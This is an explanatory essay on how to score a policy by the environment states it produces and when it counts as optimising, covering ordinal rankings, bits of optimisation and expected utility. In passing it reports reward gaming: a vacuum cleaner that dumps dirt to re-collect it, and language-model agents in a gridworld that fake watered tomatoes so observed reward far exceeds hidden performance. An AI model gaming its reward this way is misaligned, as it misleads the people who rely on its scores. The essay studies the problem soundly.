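# Scoring a policy by the states it brings about, and when a policy counts as optimising for a goal

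## Policies, environments and the trajectories they produce

A policy is anything that maps what it has observed so far to a next action. Thermostats, chess programs and the control code of a robot vacuum cleaner are all policies. When a policy acts in an environment, the two produce a trajectory, the sequence of states the environment passes through. Judging whether the policy did well requires judging that trajectory, and usually many trajectories, because chance may play a part and the policy may face more than one environment.

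The problem comes up mostly in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how to recognise them. Researchers there often describe optimisation as pushing the world towards states that are high in some ranking. Turning a ranking of states into a ranking of policies takes several decisions, and reasonable people make them differently.

### The loop

At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is a full description of it at that moment. The environment emits an observation, which may reveal only part of the state. The policy receives the observation, updates its memory and outputs an action. The environment receives the action, its state changes, and the next step begins.

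*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates this with a toy example. A vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares, left and right, each of which is clean or dirty. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, but nothing about the other square. Its rule is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. Suppose it starts on the left with both squares dirty.

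| Step | State (position; left square, right square) | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on left; dirty, dirty | left, dirty | suck |
| 1 | on left; clean, dirty | left, clean | move right |
| 2 | on right; clean, dirty | right, dirty | suck |
| 3 | on right; clean, clean | right, clean | move left |
| 4 | on left; clean, clean | left, clean | move right |

The second column is the trajectory. The cleaner receives the same observation at steps 1 and 4, although the states differ because the right square is still dirty at step 1. This rule needs no memory, but a cleaner that stopped for good once both squares were clean would need some, because it can't tell from "left, clean" alone whether the right square is also clean.

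Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, writes the same loop as a handful of functions. Let $S$ be the set of environment states and $M$ the set of states that the policy's memory can be in. The function $\text{obs}$ turns an environment state into an observation, $\Phi_\pi$ updates the memory, $\text{act}$ reads an action off the memory, and $\Phi_{\text{env}}$ updates the environment. One full turn of the loop is then

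$$s_{t+1} = \Phi_{\text{env}}\big(s_t,\ \text{act}(\Phi_\pi(m_t,\ \text{obs}(s_t)))\big)$$

which one reads from the inside out: observe, remember, act, and let the world respond. Altair lets observations and actions be single bits to keep things simple (the vacuum cleaner would need a slightly larger alphabet). He also keeps the policy outside the environment that it acts on. Real policies are part of the world they change, and Altair accepts the simplification because theories of such embedded agents are much harder to build.

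*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives an older version without the memory, in which an agent function takes the entire history of observations and returns an action. The two versions are nearly equivalent here, since a memory can store whatever part of the history matters. In the paper's basic setting, the environment is deterministic and has a fixed starting state, so the agent function $f$ and the environment $E$ together determine the whole state history, written $\text{effects}(f, E)$. When chance is involved, a policy in an environment produces a probability distribution over trajectories instead of a single trajectory.

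### Policies, agents and environment classes

The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Altair uses the term without most of its usual assumptions. His policies need not involve a reward, discounting of the future or any particular access to the state.

He avoids "agent" because authors use the word in very different ways and because it implies a commitment he wants to leave open. The textbook *Foundations of computational agents* counts worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries as agents. Russell and Norvig remark that even a pocket calculator could be treated as an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would hardly help anyone understand it. The page *Agent*, from Altair's research group Dovetail, has a much stricter list of requirements, which includes a boundary with the environment,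 input and output channels, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses the model and values to pick actions. In *Agent structure problem*, Dovetail's researchers conjecture that whatever behaves like an agent probably has such a structure inside. Investigating that conjecture requires a vocabulary that doesn't already assume it.

The meaning of "trajectory" also varies between literatures. In *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), a paper on comparing agents built from language models, a trajectory is the record of observations and actions exchanged between an agent and its task. Altair's trajectories contain only environment states, including anything the policy did not observe.

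An environment class is the set of environments in which the evaluator tries a policy. It might hold different mazes, different sets of training data or different laws of physics. Each environment includes the way its state is turned into an observation, so two environments can have identical dynamics and differ only in what the policy observes. Altair asks that all members share one set of possible states, so that results can be compared across them, and that the class be diverse. If it contained only mazes without loops, and the test were whether the policy ever reached the exit, the rule "keep to the left wall" would always pass without showing anything interesting about agency.

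### Why the score goes on states

A performance measure is the evaluator's rule for scoring a policy by the trajectories it produces. It should score what happens to the world, because scoring the policy's actions or observations instead does not work.

A policy can be scored by its actions, as when a vacuum cleaner is graded by how much dirt it sucks up in a shift. Russell and Norvig point out that a cleaner can maximise this figure by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Their remedy is to award one point for each clean square at each time step. Suppose we add an action that empties the bag, put one unit of dirt on each square, and run for 1,000 steps from the start in the table above. The simple rule sucks up 2 units of dirt in total, while a cleaner that stays on the left square and alternates between sucking and emptying sucks up 500. If we instead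 count clean squares after each step, the simple rule scores 1,998 points and the dumper scores 500. Russell and Norvig's general advice is to design the measure around what one wants in the environment, not around how one thinks the policy ought to behave.

An evaluator who scores states needs access to them, and the quantity that is easiest to measure is often the wrong one to score. In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) give the example of a cleaner that is scored by the weight of dirt it collects and so brings in a fresh load each morning. They add that the cleanliness of a floor is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

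An evaluator may also care about how the work is done. Russell and Norvig suggest a possible penalty for electricity use and noise. A sufficiently full description of the state can capture much of this, for example by including the electricity meter reading. A measure defined on states is therefore less restrictive than it might appear.

Scoring a policy by its observations is unreliable because the policy can change what it observes without changing the state of the environment. Russell and Norvig insist on scoring environment states for this reason, since an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could succeed perfectly by deluding itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces small grid environments, each with a reward that the policy receives and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. In one of them, the policy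 earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can use a bucket to make them look watered whether or not they are. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reran these environments with agents built from language models. In the tomato garden, on one random seed, observed reward averaged 7.33 and hidden performance averaged 3.51. A single seed is thin evidence about language models in general, but it illustrates how wide the gap can be even in a small environment.

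Leike and colleagues concede that grading a policy on something it cannot observe may seem unfair. They reply that such situations are likely to arise wherever safety matters, and that a suitable algorithm can sometimes find the right behaviour even when the reward it starts with is wrong. A simpler reply is that fairness to the policy doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what happened to the tomatoes.

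### The measure belongs to the evaluator

Russell and Subramanian use the term "utility function" for a performance measure that assigns a number to each state history. They describe it as "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the problem the designer has to solve. A design may represent the utility function explicitly, but it doesn't have to.

The vacuum cleaner's rule refers only to the square underneath it, not to a clean floor. Yet Russell and Norvig claim that, if clean squares stay clean and moves are not penalised, no other policy has a higher expected score on the clean-square measure. If the measure also subtracts a point for each move, the same cleaner with the same rule does badly, because it moves back and forth forever even after the floor is clean.

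The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* draws the same distinction with a robot that shoots at blue things. Its makers may have wanted it to attack enemies in blue uniforms. The essay argues that this goal was the makers', and that crediting the robot itself with a goal of minimising blue confuses levels, because the robot simply executes the behaviour in its code.

Altair notes that a policy can score well on one utility function while trying to increase a different one, if the two are similar enough. For example, a cleaner that only wants the right-hand square clean will clean both squares if dirt drifts across from the left. It may then score the same on floor cleanliness as a cleaner that wants the whole floor clean. If a carpet stopped the drift, the first cleaner would no longer have a reason to clean the left square, but the second still would. A high score is therefore a fact about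 the policy's trajectories, and claims about what the policy represents or wants need a separate argument.

### Altair's filter

Altair wants the measure for a particular use. Run every policy in some large class in every environment, up to time $t$, and give each policy $\pi$ a number $\text{perf}(\pi, t)$ for its performance across the lot. Then keep only those that reach a threshold $r$:

$$\text{POL}(t, r) = \{\pi \mid \text{perf}(\pi, t) \geq r\}$$

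Look-up tables make it harder to say what high-scoring policies have in common. A look-up table lists an action for every possible sequence of observations and contains no reasoning, yet for any policy that scores well there could be a table that behaves identically. But these tables are enormous, because each sequence needs its own row and even one-bit observations give more than a million possible sequences of length 20. Altair therefore adds an upper bound on the length of a policy's description, which excludes the tables but allows shorter policies that compress the same behaviour.

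With one-bit actions there are only $2^t$ possible action sequences up to time $t$, so only finitely many scores are attainable, and an evaluator who keeps raising the threshold $r$ will eventually exclude every policy. Altair therefore proposes measuring how far a policy falls short of the ideal score.

All of this depends on $\text{perf}$, which Altair leaves almost entirely unspecified. He suggests one condition, that a policy must score lower than another if every state it produces is worse than every state the other produces. Expected utility, a probability-weighted average of numbers assigned to the outcomes, seems to him the most natural way to fill in the rest. But he suspects that less would be enough, ideally only an ordering of the states. He is unsure when such an ordering yields a sufficiently expressive ordering of collections of trajectories.

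### Four policies to compare

Russell and Norvig also ask which of two cleaners is preferable when both achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by cleaning energetically and taking long breaks. They call this a deep philosophical question and set it as an exercise.

In a simple example, an environment has four states, which are D, C, B and A from worst to best. Four policies produce the following trajectories.

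| Policy | Trajectory |
|---|---|
| Steady | B for ever |
| Late | C, C, C, then A for ever |
| Early | A, A, A, then D for ever |
| Gambler | A for ever or D for ever, at even odds |

Which policy does best? Readers may want to choose an answer before reading on, and note what they based it on. Altair's condition doesn't help here, because in none of the six possible pairings are all of one policy's states worse than all of the other's, even counting both of Gambler's possible outcomes.

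A reader who compared Steady with Gambler probably guessed how much better A is than B, and how much worse D is. The ranking gives only the order of the four states, so the evaluator has to decide whether ranks are enough or whether the states need numbers. Comparing Late with Steady also requires deciding which moments count, because three poor steps at the start have to be weighed against an endless stretch in the best state. Someone who cares mainly about the near future may not want to wait.

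The table also covers only one environment. Early might do well in another environment and Steady might fail there, so the evaluator must decide which environments to include and how heavily to weigh each. To say that a policy optimises, rather than just beats a rival, the evaluator must also set a threshold. Steady keeps the world in B, its second-best state, forever, but if the environment started in B and would have stayed there anyway, a policy that did nothing would have achieved the same result.

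## Ranking states without giving them numbers

A state ordering ranks the states of an environment from worse to better. If B is better than C and C is better than D, then B must be better than D. The ordering must also cover every pair of states, although two states may rank equally. In the four-state example above, A is the best state and D the worst, but the ordering does not determine whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

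Some researchers think that an ordering of states is enough to define optimisation. On their view, a system optimises when its state moves up some ordering over time. This works well for identifying whether a system is optimising, but when outcomes depend on chance, an ordering often can't determine which of two policies does better.

### Why an ordering might be enough

Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, imagines dropping probes all over a foggy planet. The probes roll into craters hidden by the fog and gather in clusters far from where they landed. A rocket from a later mission flies rock samples back to Earth. The rocket needs sensors, computers and cooling systems to do this, whereas a probe could reach the bottom of a crater with almost any internal structure. Altair counts both as optimising systems. In the crater example, a state ranks higher the lower the probe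 is. In the rocket example, states with the samples safely on Earth rank highest, and nearly all the others tie for last.

A state's rank doesn't depend on what happens next. A state where the samples are still waiting in the rocket ranks no higher than one where they blew up after launch, because the samples aren't on Earth in either state. Someone could estimate how likely a state is to lead to a better one, but they would need to rank the states first.

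Altair's other main example is biological evolution. Nobody wrote down a target for it and no part of the biosphere is in charge of it, yet it plainly differs from ordinary chemistry. Some definitions require an optimiser to search internally through options and score them against an explicit objective. Altair considers these definitions too restrictive because they exclude both evolution and the crater. When a reader suggested that a solar flare would qualify under his definition, he agreed that it probably would. He wants to understand optimisation in general before turning to agents, which he regards as a more complicated special case.

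*Order-theoretic optimization*, one of a set of pages from Altair's group Dovetail, makes a more general argument. (Altair says in *About this wiki* that he wrote the pages himself and that their claims about optimisation are the group's opinion.) A theorem applies to the real world only where its premises hold. A theorem about orderings has fewer premises than one that also needs numbers, so it's more likely to apply and may be easier to understand. The page treats even time as an ordering, because the definition depends only on which of two moments comes first.

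Assigning numbers to the states would also require a choice that the ordering doesn't support. The values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 10, 1000 express the same ranking of four states. Altair therefore describes his ordering as "emphatically not a utility function".

He argues in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) that utility functions belong to agents. Suppose there are five states, ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the world is in state 3. An agent can choose a 30% chance of state 2 and a 70% chance of state 4, or a 40% chance of state 1 and a 60% chance of state 5. To choose, it has to decide how much better state 5 is than state 4, and so on. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection makes such a choice. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts the network in whichever direction reduces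 the error. In natural selection, mutations arise and some of the carriers die.

Dovetail's *Optimization* builds this into a hierarchy of measures. With only an ordering of states, we can ask how far up the ordering a system moved and how long it took. Adding a probability distribution over states lets us measure the movement in bits, as explained below. The hierarchy includes expected utility only when an identifiable part of the system is responsible for the optimisation.

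This division isn't strict. One respondent to Altair points out that a ball rolling downhill might get stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. These frequencies could serve as weights on the states, even though the ball isn't an agent. The respondent admits that deriving the weights from the ball's behaviour and then measuring the ball against them would be somewhat circular. Altair doesn't rule out that someone could redescribe gradient descent as maximising expected utility, but he says he hasn't needed such ideas to understand optimisation.

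Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier essays were the starting point for Altair's work, has a narrower view of what counts as optimisation. In *Optimization*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, he describes it as a viewpoint to adopt when it helps with prediction. It's easier to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win than to predict its next move. For a ball on a complicated mountain, an observer can work out which pit it will get stuck in by following the local slope, but will get it wrong by assuming that the ball is heading for the foot of the mountain. Yudkowsky concludes that it makes sense to regard Stockfish as more of an optimiser than the ball. He also counts natural selection as an optimiser.

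This disagreement is partly about what the word "optimisation" means, and both men describe the target of optimisation with an ordering. But Yudkowsky's example exposes a weakness in the broad definition. If lower positions rank higher, the ball moves up the ordering until it stops in a pit halfway down, and its progress to that point counts as optimisation. With enough freedom in choosing the ordering, almost anything could count, a problem that Altair acknowledges and that needs separate treatment later.

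### What an ordering can decide under chance

Scoring policies requires comparing them, which is harder than checking whether a state is moving up the ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization* says that determining which of two trajectories optimises more strongly typically takes more structure than an ordering, such as a probability distribution or even a utility function. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* says that even an ideal process could mean one that ends at the top of the ordering, one that climbs there all the way from the bottom, or one that does so in the shortest possible time.

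Some of this difficulty comes from combining the ranks of states at different times. That part doesn't arise for Steady and Gambler, because each stays in a single state forever. Steady stays in B, and Gambler stays in A or D with equal probability, so the only remaining difficulty comes from chance.

An ordering can still rank two policies in one situation, when one policy dominates the other. This means that, for every state, the first policy is at least as likely as the second to produce a state at least that good. (Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.) Suppose a second gambler reaches A with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. It dominates the original Gambler because it is more likely to reach A, to reach B or better, and to reach C or better, and both are certain to reach at least D. We can therefore rank the second gambler higher without knowing how good A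 is. Altair's condition from the previous section can't rank this pair, because both gamblers may end up in either A or D.

Dominance is also as far as an ordering can go. To see why, give the four states any values $v$ that respect the ordering. The expected value of a policy is then

$$v(D) + [v(C)-v(D)]\,P(\text{C or better}) + [v(B)-v(C)]\,P(\text{B or better}) + [v(A)-v(B)]\,P(A)$$

Each bracket is the gap between two neighbouring states, and each gap counts in proportion to the probability of getting past it. If one policy dominates another, all of its probabilities are at least as high, so its expected value is at least as high whatever the gaps are. If neither dominates, each policy is ahead at some level, and an evaluator can give either one the higher expected value by making the gap at its level very large and the other gaps tiny. So all the sets of values that respect the ordering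 rank two policies the same way exactly when one policy dominates the other.

For Steady and Gambler, the probabilities are as follows.

| Result | Steady | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B or better | 1 | 0.5 |
| C or better | 1 | 0.5 |
| D or better | 1 | 1 |

Gambler is ahead in the top row and Steady in the next two, so neither dominates. If D is worth 0 and A is worth 100, Gambler's expected value is 50. Steady's is higher than that if B is worth 90 and lower if B is worth 10. Both sets of values fit the ordering.

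An evaluator who ranks policies by how likely they are to reach a cut-off state or better is implicitly assigning values to states, with 1 for every state at or above the cut-off and 0 for every state below it. A cut-off of B favours Steady, while a cut-off of A favours Gambler.

### Bagiński's objection

Mateusz Bagiński, who had discussed these questions with Altair, objected to the ordinal view in 2024 partly on these grounds. He describes two policies, which I will call Bold and Careful. Bold reaches the best state with probability 0.5 and the third-best with probability 0.5. Careful reaches the second-best state with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best with probability 0.01. Bagiński says an ordering gives no way to compare them.

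He is right about this pair. Bold is more likely to reach the best state (0.5 against 0), Careful is more likely to reach at least the second-best (0.99 against 0.5), and Bold is slightly more likely to reach at least the third-best (1 against 0.99). When outcomes are uncertain, an ordering of the states fails to settle which policy is better only if, as here, each policy is ahead at some level. If Careful, like Bold, had even odds between its two states, Bold would dominate it and the ordering would be enough.

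That will happen often because, as Bagiński observes, most interesting environments are uncertain from our point of view, even if the underlying physics is not. If an evaluator has to convert the ordering into numbers whenever this uncertainty matters, he doubts that the ordinal definition is very useful. He also finds it unnatural to think that two states differ only in their places in a ranking, with no meaningful distance between them.

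I think the objection works against using an ordering of states to score policies, but not against the claim that a ball or a species is optimising if its state moves up an ordering. Altair has said that he developed that claim entirely in deterministic settings, so he never had to compare lotteries. An evaluator does have to compare them when outcomes depend on chance, because each policy then offers a lottery over states. Altair himself argued that choosing between lotteries takes a utility function. His hope that an ordering might be enough to score policies is therefore hard to reconcile with his reason for giving utility functions to agents.

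The simplest conversion is to number the states by rank, so that D gets 0, C gets 1, B gets 2 and A gets 3. Bagiński considers this when discussing averages over time and calls it an unjustified hack. The same criticism applies to averages over chance, where Steady scores 2 and Gambler 1.5 only because the numbering makes all the gaps equal.

### Bits of optimisation

A less arbitrary conversion comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take the state that a process achieved and count all the states that are at least as good. Divide by the total number of states to find how likely a random pick would be to do as well. The optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over this probability:

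$$\text{bits}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{a state at least as good as } x)}$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution, which gives the probability of each state in the absence of optimisation. Counting states is the same as using a uniform reference, in which all states are equally likely. A result that only one random try in a million would match scores about 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the probability of doing as well by luck.

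Altair illustrates the measure with three coin flips, ordered by the number of heads. Three heads have a probability of 1/8 and score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because half of all sequences have at least two. To measure a change, he subtracts the bits of the starting state from those of the final state, so staying in the same state scores zero.

The formula gives every state a number using only the ordering and a probability distribution. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extend it to actions with uncertain results by averaging the bits over the possible outcomes. We can do the same for a policy. Suppose the four states are equally likely under the reference. Then A is worth 2 bits, B is worth 1, C is worth 0.415 and D is worth 0. Steady scores 1, and Gambler scores half of 2, which is also 1.

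Suppose the reference instead gives A probability 1/8, B 3/8, and C and D 1/4 each. A is now harder to reach by luck, so its score rises to 3 bits, while the other three states keep their scores. Gambler now averages 1.5 bits and scores higher than Steady.

| | Rank numbers | Bits, uniform reference | Bits, A less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
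| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Steady** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gambler** | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The ordering is the same in all three columns, but Steady wins in one, the policies tie in another, and Gambler wins in the last. The result depends on the reference distribution, where it would otherwise depend on state values.

For any increasing set of values in which the worst state gets 0, some reference distribution produces exactly those values as bits. For example, suppose an evaluator wants A to be worth 10, B to be worth 9 and C to be worth 1. The reference probability of reaching A must then be 1/1024, that of B or better 1/512, and that of C or better 1/2. Subtracting gives 1/1024 for A, 1/1024 for B, 255/512 for C and 1/2 for D. Someone who could choose the reference freely could therefore reach any verdict on Steady and Gambler that they could reach by assigning values to the states.

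The defence of the measure is that nobody should choose the reference freely, because it is meant to describe what would happen without the policy, which depends on the environment and not on anyone's preferences. But then the score measures how rare a result that good would be by default, which can differ from how valuable it is. Suppose that A is only slightly better than B, D is a disaster, and A is extremely rare. Gambler will score higher, even though hardly anyone would risk D for such a small improvement.

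Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. *Measuring Optimization Power* applies its measure, in bits, to a final outcome. He adds that judging a plan with probabilistic consequences calls for a utility function "rather than just a preference ordering". One can then ask how improbably high the plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. Policies whose outcomes depend on chance resemble such plans, and Yudkowsky did not claim that his original measure could rank them.

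### Choosing the reference distribution

*How to measure optimisation power*, an early criticism, asks what a million random tries would be. If we answer by counting states, the count depends on how we describe the world. Suppose we split A into two equally good states, one with a light on and one with it off. Only our description has changed, but there are now five equally likely states, two of them at the top. The A states fall to 1.32 bits each and B falls to 0.74, so Steady beats Gambler, 0.74 to 0.66.

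Counting impossible states distorts the score even more. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines adding a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break, all ranked below the ordinary ones. With a million such outcomes, even D scores almost 18 bits. The commenter proposes using a counterfactual reference, such as what would have happened without the optimiser. The impossible outcomes then have zero probability and don't affect the score.

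Altair accepts that the choice depends on what one wants to measure. For the crater, he uses the expectations someone might have before knowing the landscape, because a person who knows about the crater isn't surprised when a probe rolls into it. For the rocket, one could treat every position in the space around both planets as equally likely, or consider only the positions its fuel would allow, or only the orbits that pass through its launch site. The same landing scores fewer bits when the evaluator assumes more about the system.

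Garrett Baker, another participant in the discussion, finds this suspicious. He doesn't see why learning how an optimiser works should make its results less optimised. A reply gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048. With it, the room is tidy, which scores 11 bits. The score depends on what would happen without the robot, not on uncertainty about the robot, so it rises as the evaluator becomes more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy. The evaluator can test what would happen by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one of them.

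This answers Baker's objection reasonably well for a robot in a room, where it is clear what removing the robot means, but the measure still behaves badly in some cases. Bagiński suggests getting the reference distribution by running a reference policy, such as one that does nothing, and recording how likely each state is at each time. If that policy always leaves the world in C, reaching B or better has a reference probability of zero, so A and B are each worth infinitely many bits, and so are Steady and Gambler. The evaluator must add some uncertainty to get a finite answer, and the amount added will affect the result.

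Bits also don't measure how hard the result was to achieve. Another participant imagines two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but pressing the first scores far more bits. This may be acceptable if the aim is to score what happened to the world, but it's a reason not to treat bits as a measure of ability.

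Yudkowsky wants a high score to be evidence that an optimiser was present. A reader of his 2008 essay pointed out that it isn't always. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though luck would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. Judging whether an optimiser was present requires comparing how likely the result is with one and without one, and the bits measure only how likely it is without one.

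### A wish-list and an impossibility result

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a theory that would do for optimisation what Claude Shannon's did for information. They objected that Yudkowsky's bits don't reflect how strongly one outcome is preferred to another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes earns the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. They tried to fix this by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst one, then calculating what share of the default expected value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This fails because adding a terrible outcome, even one that never happens, means that nearly all of the value comes from avoiding it. The policy then gets almost no credit for anything else.

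They also examined a proposal by John Wentworth that turns state values into a probability distribution, with better states more probable. Maximising expected value is then equivalent to minimising the number of bits needed to describe the outcome. But the bits gained are just the expected value gained, in the same units, so doubling all the values doubles the bits, although it changes no preference between lotteries.

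In a follow-up later in 2023, the two authors wrote down what they wanted. The measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a set of state values. It should meet these conditions:

- Small changes in the inputs never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all the state values by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to all the state values leaves the score unchanged.
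- The score is zero if the action leaves expected value at its default level.
- An action with a higher expected value gets a higher score.
- An action that mixes two others at random gets the corresponding average of their scores.
- The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last condition is informal. The authors meant that the measure should give some insight that expected value doesn't, without being easily changed by irrelevant outcomes.

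They proved that any measure meeting the other six conditions is expected value, possibly on a different scale. The averaging condition requires the measure to score each outcome and average the scores. The condition on higher expected value requires these averages to rank all actions just as the original state values do. A standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores are the original values, up to a choice of zero and unit. The condition about the default fixes the zero, leaving only the unit to choose.

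One commenter had proposed measuring the improvement in expected value in standard deviations of the default distribution. Where the standard deviation isn't zero, this measure fits the theorem, because it is expected value with a particular zero and unit. The proof doesn't rule out a more interesting choice of unit. The authors call their result "moderately strong evidence" that the seven conditions can't all hold, which seems fair because one of the conditions is a matter of taste.

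Yudkowsky's bits satisfy the two conditions about rescaling and the one about averaging, but fail the other three formal conditions. The paper's example has three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble at even odds between the best and worst outcomes averages 0.79 bits, although its expected value is only 2. This is the same comparison as the one between Steady and Gambler, except that the state values are now given and ranking the actions by bits reverses their order by expected value.

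A policy that changes nothing also doesn't necessarily score zero. In the four-state example with a uniform reference, a policy that leaves the default distribution unchanged scores 0.85 bits on average, so Steady, at 1 bit, is only slightly ahead of doing nothing. Subtracting the default's average would fix this case, but bits and expected value would still disagree about other policies.

The authors' preferred way out is to give up the averaging condition. Scott Garrabrant suggested to them that the amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance to the world that could have achieved a result at least as good. If $p$ is the default distribution and $p_a$ is the one that the action produces, the score is

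$$\min_{p'} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

where $p'$ ranges over all distributions with an expected value at least as high as that of $p_a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An action that disturbs the world a great deal gets no credit for the disturbance it didn't need. If an action makes things worse, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the default.

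Suppose the default is uniform over the four states and their values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Gambler's expected value is 1.5, the same as the default's, so it scores zero despite the disturbance it causes. Steady's expected value is 2. The least disruptive way to reach that average is to shift some probability towards A while leaving every state possible, which gives Steady a score of about 0.15 bits. A policy that guaranteed A would score infinity, because only a distribution that rules out every lower state has an expected value of 3.

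Garrabrant's measure meets all the formal conditions except averaging, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't find it obviously weird. But it still needs state values as an input, and it ranks policies that improve on the default just as expected value does. It adds a scale for the size of the improvement. The two authors wonder whether the search was misguided, since state values may already measure optimisation as directly as anything could.

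## Giving states numbers and taking the expected total

An evaluator who gives each state a number, its state value, can do two things that a ranking doesn't allow. Gains at one moment can offset losses at another, and good outcomes can be weighed against bad ones by their probabilities. The usual performance measure does both. For a run of $n$ steps, it is

$$\text{perf}(\pi, n) = \sum_{e} P(e) \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \pi, e)\,\big[v(s_1) + v(s_2) + \dots + v(s_n)\big]$$

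The bracket adds up the values $v$ of the states along one trajectory $\tau$. $P(\tau \mid \pi, e)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces that trajectory in environment $e$, so the inner sum is the policy's expected total in that environment. $P(e)$ is the weight the evaluator gives the environment. Choosing these weights is a separate problem, and the examples below use only one environment.

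An expected total depends only on how likely each state is at each step. Gambler tosses its coin once and then stays in A or D forever. A policy that tossed the coin again at every step would have the same expected total, although it would hardly ever spend a long run entirely in D. An evaluator who thinks this difference matters needs another measure.

### The example over four steps

Suppose that D, C, B and A are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the evaluation ends after four steps. The third column below gives the expected totals, and the last column gives them when A is worth only 2.1.

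| Policy | First four states | Total if A = 3 | Total if A = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A, A, A, D | 9 | 6.3 |
| Steady | B, B, B, B | 8 | 8 |
| Late | C, C, C, A | 6 | 5.1 |
| Gambler | all A or all D, at even odds | 6 | 4.2 |

Both columns rank the four states in the same order, with A best, but Early wins in one and Steady in the other. Early and Steady tie when A is worth 8/3. If A is worth more than 4, even Gambler beats Steady, because it spends two of the four steps in A on average. The result depends on the sizes of the numbers, so the evaluator needs some justification for them.

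### Where the sizes come from

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification in the 1940s. Their idea was to ask for preferences between lotteries as well as between certain outcomes. A ranking alone couldn't settle the choice between Steady and Gambler, but a person who can make such choices consistently has revealed how large the gaps between outcomes are. "Consistently" here means that the preferences satisfy four axioms:

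- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the evaluator prefers one of them or is indifferent. Having no opinion isn't allowed.
- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred.
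- Continuity: if one lottery is best, another worst and a third in between, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose an evaluator prefers B to C and must choose between two bets on the same coin toss. The first bet gives B on heads and A on tails, and the second gives C on heads and A on tails. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. The first bet is better if the coin landed heads, and the choice makes no difference if it landed tails, so it seems reasonable to prefer the first bet before looking.

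By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected number is at least as high. The proof also shows how to find these numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between gets the probability $p$ at which the evaluator is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

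This gives a way to choose between the last two columns of the table. Suppose the evaluator must choose between a single step in B and a gamble that gives a single step in either A or D. If A is worth 3, the gamble is better when its chance of A exceeds 2/3. If A is worth 2.1, that chance must exceed about 95%. An evaluator who would take the gamble at an 80% chance of A can't consistently value A at 2.1 on this scale.

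The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves every preference unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Only the ratios of differences between the numbers are meaningful. Abel and Ho (2026) therefore argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" has no meaning apart from the preferences it stands for.

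These axioms constrain the evaluator's preferences, not the policy's behaviour. Altair points out that a policy might score well on expected utility while following strategies that come nowhere near satisfying the axioms. The same distinction answers the common objection that people often violate the axioms in psychology experiments. People can pursue a goal irrationally even if the goal can be stated consistently.

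### Why adding over time needs another axiom

An outcome in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be anything, including a whole trajectory. If outcomes are trajectories, each trajectory gets its own number, and the number for A, A, A, D needn't have any connection with the numbers for A and D. Preferences between gambles on single steps don't determine how the numbers for those steps combine, so adding them up is a further assumption.

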